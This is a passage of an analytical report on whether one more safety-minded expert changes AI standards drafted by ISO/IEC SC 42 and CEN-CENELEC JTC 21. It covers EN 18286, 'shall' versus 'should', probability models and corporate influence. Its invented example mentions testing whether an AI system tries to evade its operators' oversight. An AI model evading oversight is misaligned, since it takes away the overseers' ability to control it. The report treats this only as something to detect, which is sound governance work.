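# The counterfactual value of one additional safety-minded delegate in AI standards drafting

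## How AI standards are drafted and what counterfactual value means

Technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) set out how an organisation should manage risks, test a system, keep records or oversee the system's use. Committees of experts write them, and some laws rely on them. In the European Union, a company that follows certain standards is legally presumed to meet the matching parts of the 2024 AI Act.

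An expert whose priority is preventing severe harm might join a drafting group, attend its meetings for two years and send in comments before the group publishes its standard. The counterfactual value of her participation is the value of any difference between the published text and the text the group would have produced without her. How large that difference can be depends on who writes the text, who decides on it, and who else would have asked for the same thing.

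### The committees and the people in them

The two committees that matter most here are SC 42 and JTC 21. SC 42 is the AI subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly, and it writes international standards. JTC 21 is its European counterpart, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. According to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 under development in July 2026, while JTC 21 had 18 published and 35 under development.

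The two programmes overlap. CEN-CENELEC give JTC 21 the task of adopting suitable international standards, including those of SC 42, and of writing European ones to support EU law. In a reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had examined SC 42's management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a possible basis for Article 17 of the AI Act, which deals with quality management. It ruled the standard out because the standard and the Act differ on the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of the management system. JTC 21 has written a European standard, EN 18286, for that article. An expert who improves a sentence in an SC 42 standard therefore cannot be sure it will ever support European law.

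Working groups inside each committee draft the standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an expert joins a JTC 21 group by applying through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. She speaks there in a personal capacity. The editor keeps the draft text, and the convenor chairs the group and judges when it has reached consensus, which in standards work means that nobody important sustains an objection. An expert can stand for either role. Slides by JISC/JSA (2026), the Japanese standards organisations, describe how ISO fills them. The editor is a member of the group, is responsible for the draft's compliance with the drafting rules and holds an international position. When a convenor's term ends, there is a six-week call for candidates, followed by a six-week ballot if several people come forward.

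Working groups write the standards, but technical committees take the key decisions about them and national bodies have the last word, according to ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standardisation. Each national body runs a mirror committee, which settles the country's comments and votes. Luxembourg's mirror committee has 28 delegates and follows both SC 42 and JTC 21. A delegate to a committee meeting presents the position her mirror committee has agreed, even if she disagrees with it. She may well also serve as an expert in a working group, and could argue for a strict clause there but later accept a loose one as a delegate.

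Several other bodies take part without a vote. The EU recognises four societal stakeholder organisations: ANEC for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers, the Environmental Coalition on Standards for the environment and Small Business Standards for small firms. They can attend, submit text, comment on drafts and hold office. Small Business Standards convenes JTC 21's Working Group 2, where the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment originate, and ETUC leads a task group on widening participation. The Commission had seven officials registered as observers when it replied to the Ombudsman. They advise on what the Act requires and comment on drafts but do not write them.

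### The route of a European draft

A European standard starts as a proposed project, called a work item, which the committee's members vote on. A working group then produces working drafts until one is ready to share. At the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC send this draft to their national members, from 34 countries, for comments and a vote. The public can also comment. The working group then accepts, modifies or rejects each formal comment, a step called comment resolution. Finally, the national members approve or reject the finished text in a formal vote.

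For a harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission has requested in support of an EU law, the Commission then assesses whether the text meets the legal requirements and the request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation.

EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers, is the first AI Act standard to complete the process from drafting to citation. Its enquiry draft is dated October 2025, the month in which CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up the work, as Prickett reported in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry with a sample of the draft. Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July and the citation to 14 October 2026. The working group had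 done most of its writing before the enquiry draft, and the standard then took about a year to gain legal effect.

CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* sets out changes that will shorten the route to publication. From the first quarter of 2027, a draft that passes enquiry will normally go straight to publication, with a formal vote only if the committee has agreed technical changes after the enquiry. This probably changes when an expert should speak up. A committee that accepts a substantive comment at the enquiry stage will have to hold another four-week ballot, and a committee in a hurry may prefer to leave the point for a future revision. Making the same request inside the working group, before the enquiry, does not require an extra ballot.

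On paper, the Commission can decline to cite a standard that its assessment finds inadequate. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI Act standards and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, with how the standards fitted together, and with their structure and scope. They used a checklist for harmonised standards, under which a text should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. Even after citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference. The Commission says it cannot interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements.

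Citation matters because it creates a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a high-risk AI system that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. An authority that doubts this has to prove the contrary. The standard remains voluntary, and the enquiry draft of EN 18286 lists other ways for a provider to show compliance, including common specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards, and the provider's own technical solutions. But the cited standard is the safest route, and many firms will presumably take it once the duties for high-risk systems apply. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, partly so that the standards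 can be ready, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains.

International projects follow a similar path under the ISO/IEC Directives. They go from a preliminary work item to a new work item proposal, working draft, committee draft, draft International Standard, final draft and then publication. National bodies comment and vote along the way, but the Commission does not assess or cite the text unless it enters European law through JTC 21.

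### One word in an invented clause

This report uses a made-up example from here on. A draft European standard contains the sentence "The provider should test the AI system for severe failures before release." The safety-minded expert submits a comment asking the group to replace "should" with "shall".

In a standard, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" marks a requirement. Drafters choose such verbs carefully. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 replaces "may" with "can" in the AI Act's definition of an AI system, to follow the conventions for verbs in standards, and defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated and obligatory". Its main clauses repeatedly state what the provider "shall" do, such as establish a quality management system, determine its scope and determine a strategy for compliance.

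If the invented clause uses "should", a company can skip the test without explanation and still conform to the standard. If the Commission cites the standard on those terms, the company may also enjoy the presumption of conformity. If the clause uses "shall", a company that skips the test no longer conforms, and it must either run the test or show compliance by some other route. This change is real but limited, because the clause still gives no method, threshold or list of failures, and a firm could satisfy it with a weak test. A comment that aimed to change behaviour would probably have to supply those details too, which would give the group more to argue over.

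### Presence, acceptance and effect

Suppose the expert attends every meeting, the group accepts her comment, and the published clause reads "shall". Whether she deserves credit for the change depends on what would have happened if she had not attended.

The German mirror committee might have sent in the same comment, or a Commission official might already have warned that the Commission was unlikely to cite a clause so easy to ignore. In either case, the group might well have written "shall" anyway, and her accepted comment would then have changed nothing. The record could just as easily understate her influence. She might persuade the editor over lunch, so that the stronger verb appears in the next draft with no comment on file, or a colleague from another country might submit her argument as his own. The record would then show no success for her, although the clause would have stayed weak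 without her.

A delegate's presence, the group's acceptance of her proposals and her effect on the text each need separate evidence. Attendance lists can show that she took part, and a comment log can show that the group adopted what she asked for, but neither can show that the text would have been different without her. Public claims about influence usually provide evidence only of participation. For example, CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) states that ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements. This is good evidence that consumer experts took part, but it doesn't show which clauses, if any, would have been weaker without them.

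Outsiders can rarely see even the comment log. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the participating bodies, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who said what. According to the Commission, the committee's online platform shows no affiliation for experts beyond the national bodies that appointed them. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about the process, as the title of *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates. Fuller records would help establish who attended and which comments were accepted, but how the process would have gone with different delegates would still have to be inferred.

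### Counterfactual value, replaceability and opportunity cost

The comparison becomes clearer with a little notation. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the published clause reads "shall" if the expert takes part, and *p*₀ the probability that it does so if she does not. Let *v* be the value of having "shall" there instead of "should", in whatever unit one uses for harm prevented. Counting this clause alone, the expected counterfactual value of her participation is

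(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *v*.

If, for example, *p*₁ is 70% and *p*₀ is 55%, she adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a binding clause. Someone who looked only at the outcome and credited her with the full 70% would overstate her effect nearly fivefold. The formula can also give a negative result. If her insistence hardened the opposition and the group deleted the clause altogether, her presence would have made the standard worse.

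Replaceability is the extent to which someone or something else would have produced the same result, and it is reflected in *p*₀. That could be another expert from her own country, a trade unionist, a company engineer who dislikes vague clauses, or the Commission's checklist. If her seat would have gone to another safety expert of similar ability, *p*₀ is close to *p*₁ and she adds little. If it would have stayed empty or gone to someone hostile to the change, the difference between *p*₀ and *p*₁ is larger. A realistic estimate should weight these cases by their likelihood. It should also allow for delay. If a revision some years later would have brought in "shall" anyway, her contribution is to have the stronger clause in force for those years.

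Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of her time. Suppose the comment and the meetings around it take 200 hours, another invented figure, and her best alternative is to spend them designing tests for severe failures at a government AI safety institute. She gives up the counterfactual value of that work, which needs the same subtraction because the institute might have hired someone equally good. Opportunity cost affects whether she was right to go, not whether the clause changes. Even a very small effect on the standard can be the best use of her time if her alternatives would have achieved less, while a real effect doesn't rule out that she had something better to do.

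### Who counts as safety-minded

"Safety-minded" here describes anyone whose first priority is preventing severe harm from AI systems, including harm from systems that their operators cannot control. The term applies regardless of job title and does not imply that other participants are careless.

Many of them want similar clauses for their own reasons. A product-safety engineer may insist on testing before release because an untested component can injure someone nearby, while an equality specialist may insist on it because an untested hiring tool can shut out a whole group of applicants before anybody notices. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 covers both concerns in one clause, which obliges the provider to maintain the quality management system so as to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft also defines harm to include both injury and interference with a person's rights,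 and a note to its definition of verification mentions testing in real-world conditions as one way to check controls on risks to fundamental rights. Besides the four recognised organisations, the Commission names the children's rights group 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and the group Algorithm Audit as active participants in the AI Act work.

For the invented clause, this raises *p*₀, because several people in the room might ask for "shall" on general grounds. A narrower request would have fewer allies. Suppose the expert wanted the pre-release test to check whether a system tries to evade its operators' oversight. The engineer and the equality specialist might not object, but neither would be likely to write the comment. If nobody else would raise the point, her entire chance of getting it into the text counts as her counterfactual effect. That chance may be small, since she would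 have to persuade a group to require a test that most of its members had not thought to ask for.

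## The view that one more safety expert can change a great deal

Some people who want more safety specialists in standards work think an expert has a fair chance of getting even an unfamiliar test into a standard. They argue that few people write the text and that regulators and customers later rely on it. The argument dates to at least 2019, and some organisations that send experts to JTC 21 and SC 42 still make a version of it.

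### The 2019 case for joining

Cihon (2019), then a research affiliate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the case at length in *Standards for AI Governance*. He worried that states and companies competing to develop AI would neglect safety. He thought existing standards bodies could supply common international rules, because firms had already taken on costly duties under their standards. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, even though certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. He acknowledged that it had not solved the larger environmental problems, and he expected AI standards to be only a partial solution too.

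Cihon based his case for the individual expert on the procedures of standards bodies. These bodies generally require technical reasons for any change to a text, which favours people with technical knowledge. An expert can join a working group while keeping her research job, and she helps write text that can acquire legal force, whereas advice given in testimony to a parliament may never reach the statute. Cihon concluded that a single researcher's engagement could be "quite impactful". He inferred this from how the bodies work, not from the record of any particular researcher.

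He also found leading AI research organisations that shared his concerns "conspicuously absent" from standards work. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft took part in the US mirror committee for SC 42, and none took part in the British one. ISO's AI projects mainly served market efficiency, while those of IEEE, an engineers' association that writes its own standards, mainly addressed ethical concerns.

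Cihon therefore urged AI researchers to join their national mirror committees and seek working group seats from there. He thought the most valuable place was probably SC 42's group on trustworthiness, which was writing a technical report on the robustness of neural networks. He wanted them to start before AI standards became as politicised as those for 5G mobile networks. But he did not expect technical skill to be enough. Researchers had expertise and money, he wrote, but they lacked current information about the committees and did not know how to work within them. A newcomer would presumably need time to learn both before having much influence.

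### Which laboratories take part now

The absence that Cihon described has at least partly ended. The US mirror committee belongs to INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards. INCITS's *AI* shows that the committee's officers in May 2024 included a vice chair from Google and an international representative from Microsoft. A list of participants that INCITS published around the same time includes Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had funded Cihon's report. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but neither is Google, so the list is probably incomplete and their absence is weak evidence that they did not take part.

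Newer evidence links more of the laboratories to standards work on severe risks. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites experts to work on an INCITS framework for risks to public safety and security from the most advanced general-purpose systems, including new cybersecurity and biological threats. The executive director of the Frontier Model Forum publicly backed the project and was due to chair a discussion of it in July 2026 with speakers from Microsoft, the US standards institute NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta.

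It is not clear from the Forum's backing which of its members have sent people to draft the framework. Laboratories' involvement in Europe is harder to establish, because JTC 21's online platform does not show experts' employers. Still, anyone making Cihon's argument can no longer assume that the leading laboratories have stayed away. The case for sending a safety-minded expert now depends more on what she would ask for that a laboratory's own expert would not.

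### Writing the standards before lawmakers need them

A few years after Cihon's report, while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung renewed his call on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. They wrote about transformative AI, which usually means AI that could change society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did.

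O'Keefe and colleagues wanted safety researchers to start building the capacity to write standards before safety methods were ready, because building it takes years. Preventing catastrophic failures requires someone to identify measures that work and governments to make the leading developers adopt them. Lawmakers often avoid writing such technical measures themselves. In the United States they may refer to a standard that a private body has already written, while in the EU they often pass general duties and leave the details to standards bodies. If nobody has turned good safety methods into standards by the time lawmakers act, they may overlook those methods.

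They suspected that people focused on transformative AI were underrepresented on the committees. They also thought existing standards bodies might prove unsuitable, in which case safety researchers might need to create a new one. They warned that procedures could be slow and that industry could capture the process. In a footnote, they cautioned safety researchers against reallocating their time lightly, because it is very valuable.

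One of the first commenters mentioned "my initial report" and was evidently Cihon himself. He shared the concern about researchers' time and suggested that laboratories employ dedicated staff to follow the committees. Those staff could bring a safety researcher to a single meeting or collect her comments on a draft. He also conceded that standards rarely influence the most advanced developers, because standards usually spread good practice from them to everyone else.

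Cihon, one of the main advocates of joining, still regarded its effect as hard to measure, which is the central difficulty in estimating counterfactual value. In the same comment, he said he wanted participants to publish their submissions, partly to give researchers data on how effective standards engagement is, which he called "itself a challenging question".

### What independent experts claim to add

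James Gealy is head of standardisation at SaferAI, a French organisation that works to reduce extreme risks from advanced AI. He is co-project leader of JTC 21's standard on AI risk management, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. He also edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, which covers benchmarking advanced language models and red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make them fail. He previously spent fifteen years in the space industry, according to OECD's *James Gealy*. His roles are good evidence that an expert from outside the large companies can obtain a central drafting position, but they do not show how the standards would have read with someone else in his place.

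*Standards Researcher*, a job-board entry for a post at SaferAI, suggests what the organisation thinks it contributes. The successful applicant would argue for "precise, effective language" and represent an "independent, mission-driven perspective". The board generated this summary with AI, so the wording may not be SaferAI's own. The reasoning is probably that a company may have to comply with the clauses its expert writes, which gives it a reason to prefer loose wording. An independent expert sells no product and can argue for a strict test without adding to her employer's costs.

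AI Standards Lab instead emphasises contributing finished text. It began in March 2023 as a pilot project led by Koen Holtman at the AI Safety Camp. By December 2023 it was recruiting research analysts to review the AI safety literature and rewrite it as contributions to JTC 21, following an internal style guide. The contributions were to be checklists of risk sources, harms and measures against them, with a focus on frontier systems.

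In the invented example, such an analyst would draft the clause on testing whether a system evades its operators' oversight, list the behaviours to look for and describe how to test for them. A company engineer could write the same material, but his employer may have little reason to pay for his time. A safety researcher may know the tests well but not how to write them as requirements.

In an overview of the European process, which Holtman helped to update in 2025, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) explain that CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who draft standards. The code of conduct requires those experts to work for the benefit of the European community, even if whoever pays their salary would prefer otherwise. A company's expert formally owes the same duty as an independent one, so the case for independence assumes that salaries influence people despite the code.

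According to Pouget and colleagues, some respondents to the Commission's consultations wanted more independent experts, partly to build trust and partly because the committees need enough workers to finish on time. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) found that civil-society groups lack the funds and time to take part. An organisation that pays a safety-minded expert may therefore fill a place that would otherwise stay empty, rather than displace another independent expert.

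Both organisations have an interest in people believing that independent experts matter. AI Standards Lab was seeking funding when it published its case, in a post that was also a job advertisement. SaferAI claims "significant contributions" at JTC 21 to risk management for language models in *Head of Policy*, another recruitment page. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Chief Operating Officer (COO)*, an advertisement for a job at SaferAI, asks the recruit to secure more than $1 million in committed funding within six months. The organisations' experts may well know better than outsiders what happens in drafting meetings, but claims made to attract donors and staff need support from someone with less to gain.

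### The argument in five premises

Together, these sources supply an argument that none of them states in full. Premises 1 to 3 are reasons to think that *p*₁, the chance of getting the clause with the expert, is much higher than *p*₀, the chance without her. Premises 4 and 5 are reasons to think that *v*, the value of having the clause, is large. Even a 5% chance of adding a clause that nobody else would have proposed could justify the effort if the clause helps to prevent a severe accident.

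1. Few people do the drafting. A group may have many members while a handful of volunteers produce most of its text. Public appeals for help fit this picture. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21 prEN AI*, for example, asks experts on accuracy and robustness to join one of two JTC 21 working groups. Under the acceleration measures that CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted in October of that year, small groups of already active experts were to finish drafts, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). That would strengthen the experts already inside and make it harder for one more to matter. The premise would be false if drafting records showed many members writing similar shares of the text, or the whole group routinely rewriting what its drafters brought.

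2. Whoever brings finished text tends to set the wording. A group short of time will probably find it easier to amend a complete clause than to write one from a general concern. AI Standards Lab's method depends on this, and Cihon likewise suggested developing some standards independently and then transferring them to an international body. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, makes a similar case to its contributors, telling them that their tests can help shape the global framework for AI development. The premise would be false if ready-made clauses survived into published standards no more often than requests that came without wording.

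3. Few participants give priority to severe harms from AI. The evidence is thinner than the number of sources suggests. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) repeats Cihon's finding that standards work centred on market efficiency and ethics, so it is not a fresh count. The premise also weakens as people act on it, because each safety-minded expert who joins makes it likelier that someone would have raised the next one's point. It would be false if comment logs showed several participants already asking for the same clauses, or if groups adopted such clauses at meetings that no safety-minded expert attended.

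4. Law and contracts reuse the text. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". A standard could specify who has to find it acceptable and how they should decide, as Pouget and colleagues point out. They doubt that drafters can set numerical limits like those for lead in food, so much will depend on the procedures the standard describes. Outside the EU, managers at the US Department of Defense can cite a standard when they invite bids, include it in the contract and then use it to judge the contractor's compliance, according to Cihon. World Trade Organization rules also oblige member states to use suitable international standards in their product regulations, although he noted that few disputes over those rules had ended successfully. The premise would be false if regulators and buyers left the relevant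 clauses out, or if most providers chose to show compliance in some other way.

5. Published standards are hard to displace. Firms build procedures around them, and European committees usually try to build on international standards rather than overrule them. Early wording could therefore last for years. But the same advocates also praise standards for being easy to update. O’Keefe and colleagues expect revisions to be quicker than changes to regulation, which would shorten the life of a good clause as well as a bad one. And an international standard may never carry over into European law, as with ISO/IEC 42001. The premise would be false if committees regularly rewrote important clauses at the first review, or if later standards often departed from the earlier text.

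## The view that one more safety expert is outnumbered

Sceptics can accept that a few people write most of each standard and still doubt that a newcomer would change much. Many of those people work for large companies, which can send more staff, cover their travel for years and draw on decades of experience with the procedures. A safety-minded expert may win an argument in a working group but lose it in national committees and international groups that she has no time to attend.

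Much of the evidence comes from *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group critical of corporate lobbying. The group interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards work and tried to find out who sits on JTC 21. It argued that companies dominate the process and that civil society has too little say. It did not ask whether one more safety expert would be worth sending, so applying its findings to that question requires some inference.

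### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants, so the researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and listed the people whose profiles mentioned the committee. They added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and a few from other online material, such as conference speaker profiles. Some national bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees, and the researchers also counted three of those.

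| Committee | People counted | Companies | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France (AFNOR) | no total given | more than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | more than half | about 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | no figure given | fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

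In the JTC 21 sample, 54 people worked for companies and 24 for consultancies. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, most of which had only one representative. A few multinationals had several. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees in the sample, Amazon had two and Google had at least one.

The sample is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts above 200, so the researchers found at most about 70% of them. Several interviewees thought the list looked accurate, but the researchers could not confirm that everyone on it was a member. Consultants may also be more likely than civil servants to advertise the role, because mentioning JTC 21 online may win them clients, while civil servants gain little from it. The researchers saw no reason to expect such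 a bias.

A later count found the opposite. In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent the experts a questionnaire. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that outsiders cannot open, and the Commission gave no response rate when it cited them. Two months before the questionnaire went out, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still the majority.

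The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with companies, but a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire might well tick "independent". If all 24 consultants in the Observatory's sample had done so, the share from outside industry would have risen from 45% to 62%. Whether companies have a majority therefore depends partly on whom the consultants represent, which neither count can establish.

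Neither count measures how many participants are safety-minded, since that does not depend on who employs them. Companies also have different interests. DEKRA, which had two people in the sample, sells testing and certification, so it might gain from a clause that requires a test. The headcount is at best a rough guide to how many participants have a commercial reason to resist a costly requirement.

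It is an even weaker guide to who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work in practice and at most five write the standards. This supports the premise, from the case for joining, that few people do the drafting. By that count, a safety expert with enough free time could become one of perhaps six writers. But the Observatory concluded from its interviews that few participants other than the large technology firms can afford to be active. If so, most of the other five would be paid by an employer for their hours.

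### How a large firm multiplies its voice

A company with offices in several EU countries can join the national standards body in each of them, and the membership fees are minor for a multinational. Its employees can then enter JTC 21 through several national bodies, and when they speak, the other participants learn only their names and countries. One expert with long experience of AI standards described people from seven countries raising their hands to make very similar points, which looked like consensus until one realised that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, had seen an expert defend a comment from a colleague at the same company who was representing a different country.

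This could matter a good deal in a working group, where the convenor has to judge whether the members agree. Seven similar statements from seven countries look like broad support, which makes one expert's objection look like an exception. Nobody has published a record of how often companies coordinate in this way, but the accounts come from more than one person, one of whom spoke under her own name.

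Consultants can extend the same tactic to countries where a company has no office. Several of the Observatory's sources suggested that large corporations pay consultants to speak for them in the national bodies there. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interest they represent, so the claim is hard to check, and the Observatory did not identify a particular contract or client.

Companies can also prepare their positions long before a meeting. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, said that a drafting group often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company can submit its internal policy, and if the group adopts something close to it, the company can follow the finished standard at little cost. AI Standards Lab also hopes to gain influence by bringing finished text, but it has to pay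 someone to write that text, whereas a large company may already have its own on file.

An expert who gets her clause past the working group can face the same companies again in the mirror committees. At the time of the investigation, Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. They must follow the agreed national position but have some freedom in how they present it. One JTC 21 expert explained that a delegate can abstain in a way that leads others to object, or support a proposal half-heartedly.

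The complaint about company-hosted meetings is weaker. Microsoft and the Irish standards body hosted a JTC 21 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin that November. The European Commission replied that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that the meeting after Dublin was at a university in Bath. Hosting probably helps a company meet delegates informally, but no one has linked a change in a standard to the meeting's venue.

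Time and money are a more serious obstacle. An expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents. Someone who planned to take part for two years would lose more than a third of that time. Natalia Giorgi, who represents the trade union confederation ETUC, said that taking part in the meetings and consolidating all the feedback was a full-time job.

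The EU pays for some of this work. The European Commission puts its average annual support at €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for the Environmental Coalition on Standards, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. That is about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, including AI. The Commission says the grants mostly offset the organisations' costs, but that the organisations still struggle with the length of the process and the expense of taking part. A safety organisation outside the four has no such standing grant and would have to apply for project money or cover its own costs.

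### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

A European drafting group may also inherit text from an international committee where outsiders are even scarcer. Under their agreements with ISO and IEC, CEN and CENELEC give priority to international work if the resulting standards meet European legal and market needs. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones. In JTC 21, more than a third of the standards under development were highly or very highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of the international standards, six of whom worked for companies.

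People who had attended both committees said SC 42 was far less diverse than JTC 21. The four societal stakeholder organisations have no automatic right to take part in ISO and IEC work, and following it as well would double the resources they need, according to Dornier. An expert who joins only the European committee can therefore arrive after others have settled the text's structure and vocabulary.

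They may also have decided whether clauses say "shall" or "should". An expert who sits on both committees said that requirements cost industry a lot of money and that, because of lobbying by technology companies, ISO/IEC standards often contained only recommendations. If the invented clause on testing for severe failures had come from such a text, it would already have said "should" when it reached JTC 21. The safety-minded expert would then have to persuade the group to depart from an international standard, which is probably harder than choosing the verb in a new draft.

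The best-documented conflict of this kind concerned ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI. According to the same expert, participants from the United States and the large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A company already organised around 42001 would then presumably have had little more to do. The JTC 21 editor for the item was a Microsoft employee who had also edited 42001 in SC 42.

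Other experts thought ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet the Act's needs. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, explained that 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products. A company might run an orderly management system and still sell a dangerous product.

They also objected to the definition of risk that ISO and IEC expect their standards to use. The European Commission describes the ISO definition as covering risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a company's hiring tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants. Under the ISO definition, the company might decide the risk is worth taking because the tool saves more money than complaints are likely to cost. Those savings do not reduce the risk to the applicants, which is the risk that matters under the Act. The expert who sat on both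 committees said the ISO definition would have let companies inappropriately balance profit against human rights.

JTC 21 settled the dispute by starting its own project and going through the text line by line. It would follow the international standard where it could and depart from it where the Act required. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays to keep the work at the international level, but offered no direct evidence of intent. The project eventually produced EN 18286.

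The companies that wanted 42001 did not get it, despite their numbers and head start, which counts against the claim that an outnumbered side always loses. But the winning side had unusual advantages. Its main objection rested on the wording of a law, the committee's chair shared it, and the Commission ruled that 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17. The absence of any one objector would probably not have changed the result. A request for a test that the Act does not plainly call for would have much less support.

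According to the expert who sat on both committees, nobody had challenged the definition of risk in SC 42 until it came up in JTC 21. An advocate of joining could argue that one person in SC 42 might have raised the problem years earlier and spared Europe some of the delay. A sceptic could reply that SC 42 was expected to use the common definition and would have rejected her objection. The sceptic is probably right about the definition itself, because a single AI committee had little freedom to change it. An early objector might still have got a note into the text warning that organisational risk leaves out harm to others.

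### Three replies

The European Commission defended the companies' presence in its answer to the Ombudsman. It argued that turning legal duties into technical specifications requires industry expertise, and that companies will be the main users of those specifications. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. It has also said that civil society is much better represented in the AI work than in standards for other product-safety laws.

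This is a good reason to have company engineers in the room, since a safety expert who wants a workable test for severe failures will need people who know how the systems break. It is a weaker reason to let the engineers outnumber everyone else, because some of the questions are not technical. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, as saying that the Act's requirements are often worded ambiguously. The "acceptable" level of risk in Article 9 is one example. Engineers can estimate how often a system will fail, but their training does not qualify them to decide how many failures other people should have to accept.

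A second reply comes from the few civil society participants and independent experts in JTC 21, who are very active in its working groups. They told the Observatory that they were making a positive difference to the protection of fundamental rights. They are well placed to know, and they had little reason to praise a process they were criticising as imbalanced. But they may overrate their own influence, and the published interviews do not link their efforts to a particular clause. Dornier was more cautious, saying that participation had grown but that its impact would be clear only after the votes.

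The third reply is that a small minority, which the sceptics cite as evidence, is not in itself a reason to expect a small effect. If hardly anyone in the group gives priority to severe harm, a missing safeguard may go unnoticed unless one more safety-minded delegate attends. Being outnumbered lowers her chance of getting the clause (*p*₁), but if nobody else would ask for it, the chance without her (*p*₀) is low too.

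A simple model shows where this argument could fail. Suppose that *n* safety-minded experts already sit in the group, that each has an independent chance *q* of noticing the gap and asking for the clause, and that the group accepts such a request with probability *a*. If *a* stays fixed, one more expert of the same kind raises the chance of getting the clause by

*a* × *q* × (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 20% and *a* is 10%, both invented figures, an expert with no allies adds 2 percentage points. An expert with five allies adds only about 0.7 points, because one of them may well have made the request anyway. On these assumptions, an expert is about three times as valuable with no allies as with five.

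But *a* may depend on how many allies she has. People are likely to take a request more seriously when several experts make it than when one does, particularly if a large company can produce seven voices against it. If the group accepts requests 40% of the time when five allies are present, the newcomer adds about 2.6 points, more than she would have added alone. The disagreement is then about how quickly acceptance rises with the number of allies, which nobody has measured for AI standards.

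Whether one expert is enough probably depends on what the expert asks for. A working group may accept a correction of an obvious error from anyone who notices it, so a lone expert adds more when few others are there to notice. A clause that would oblige every provider to pay for a new test is more likely to need several supporters, preferably including some with votes in the mirror committees. An organisation that can afford several experts might do better to assign them all to one contested standard than to send one to each working group.

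### Pressure to open the process

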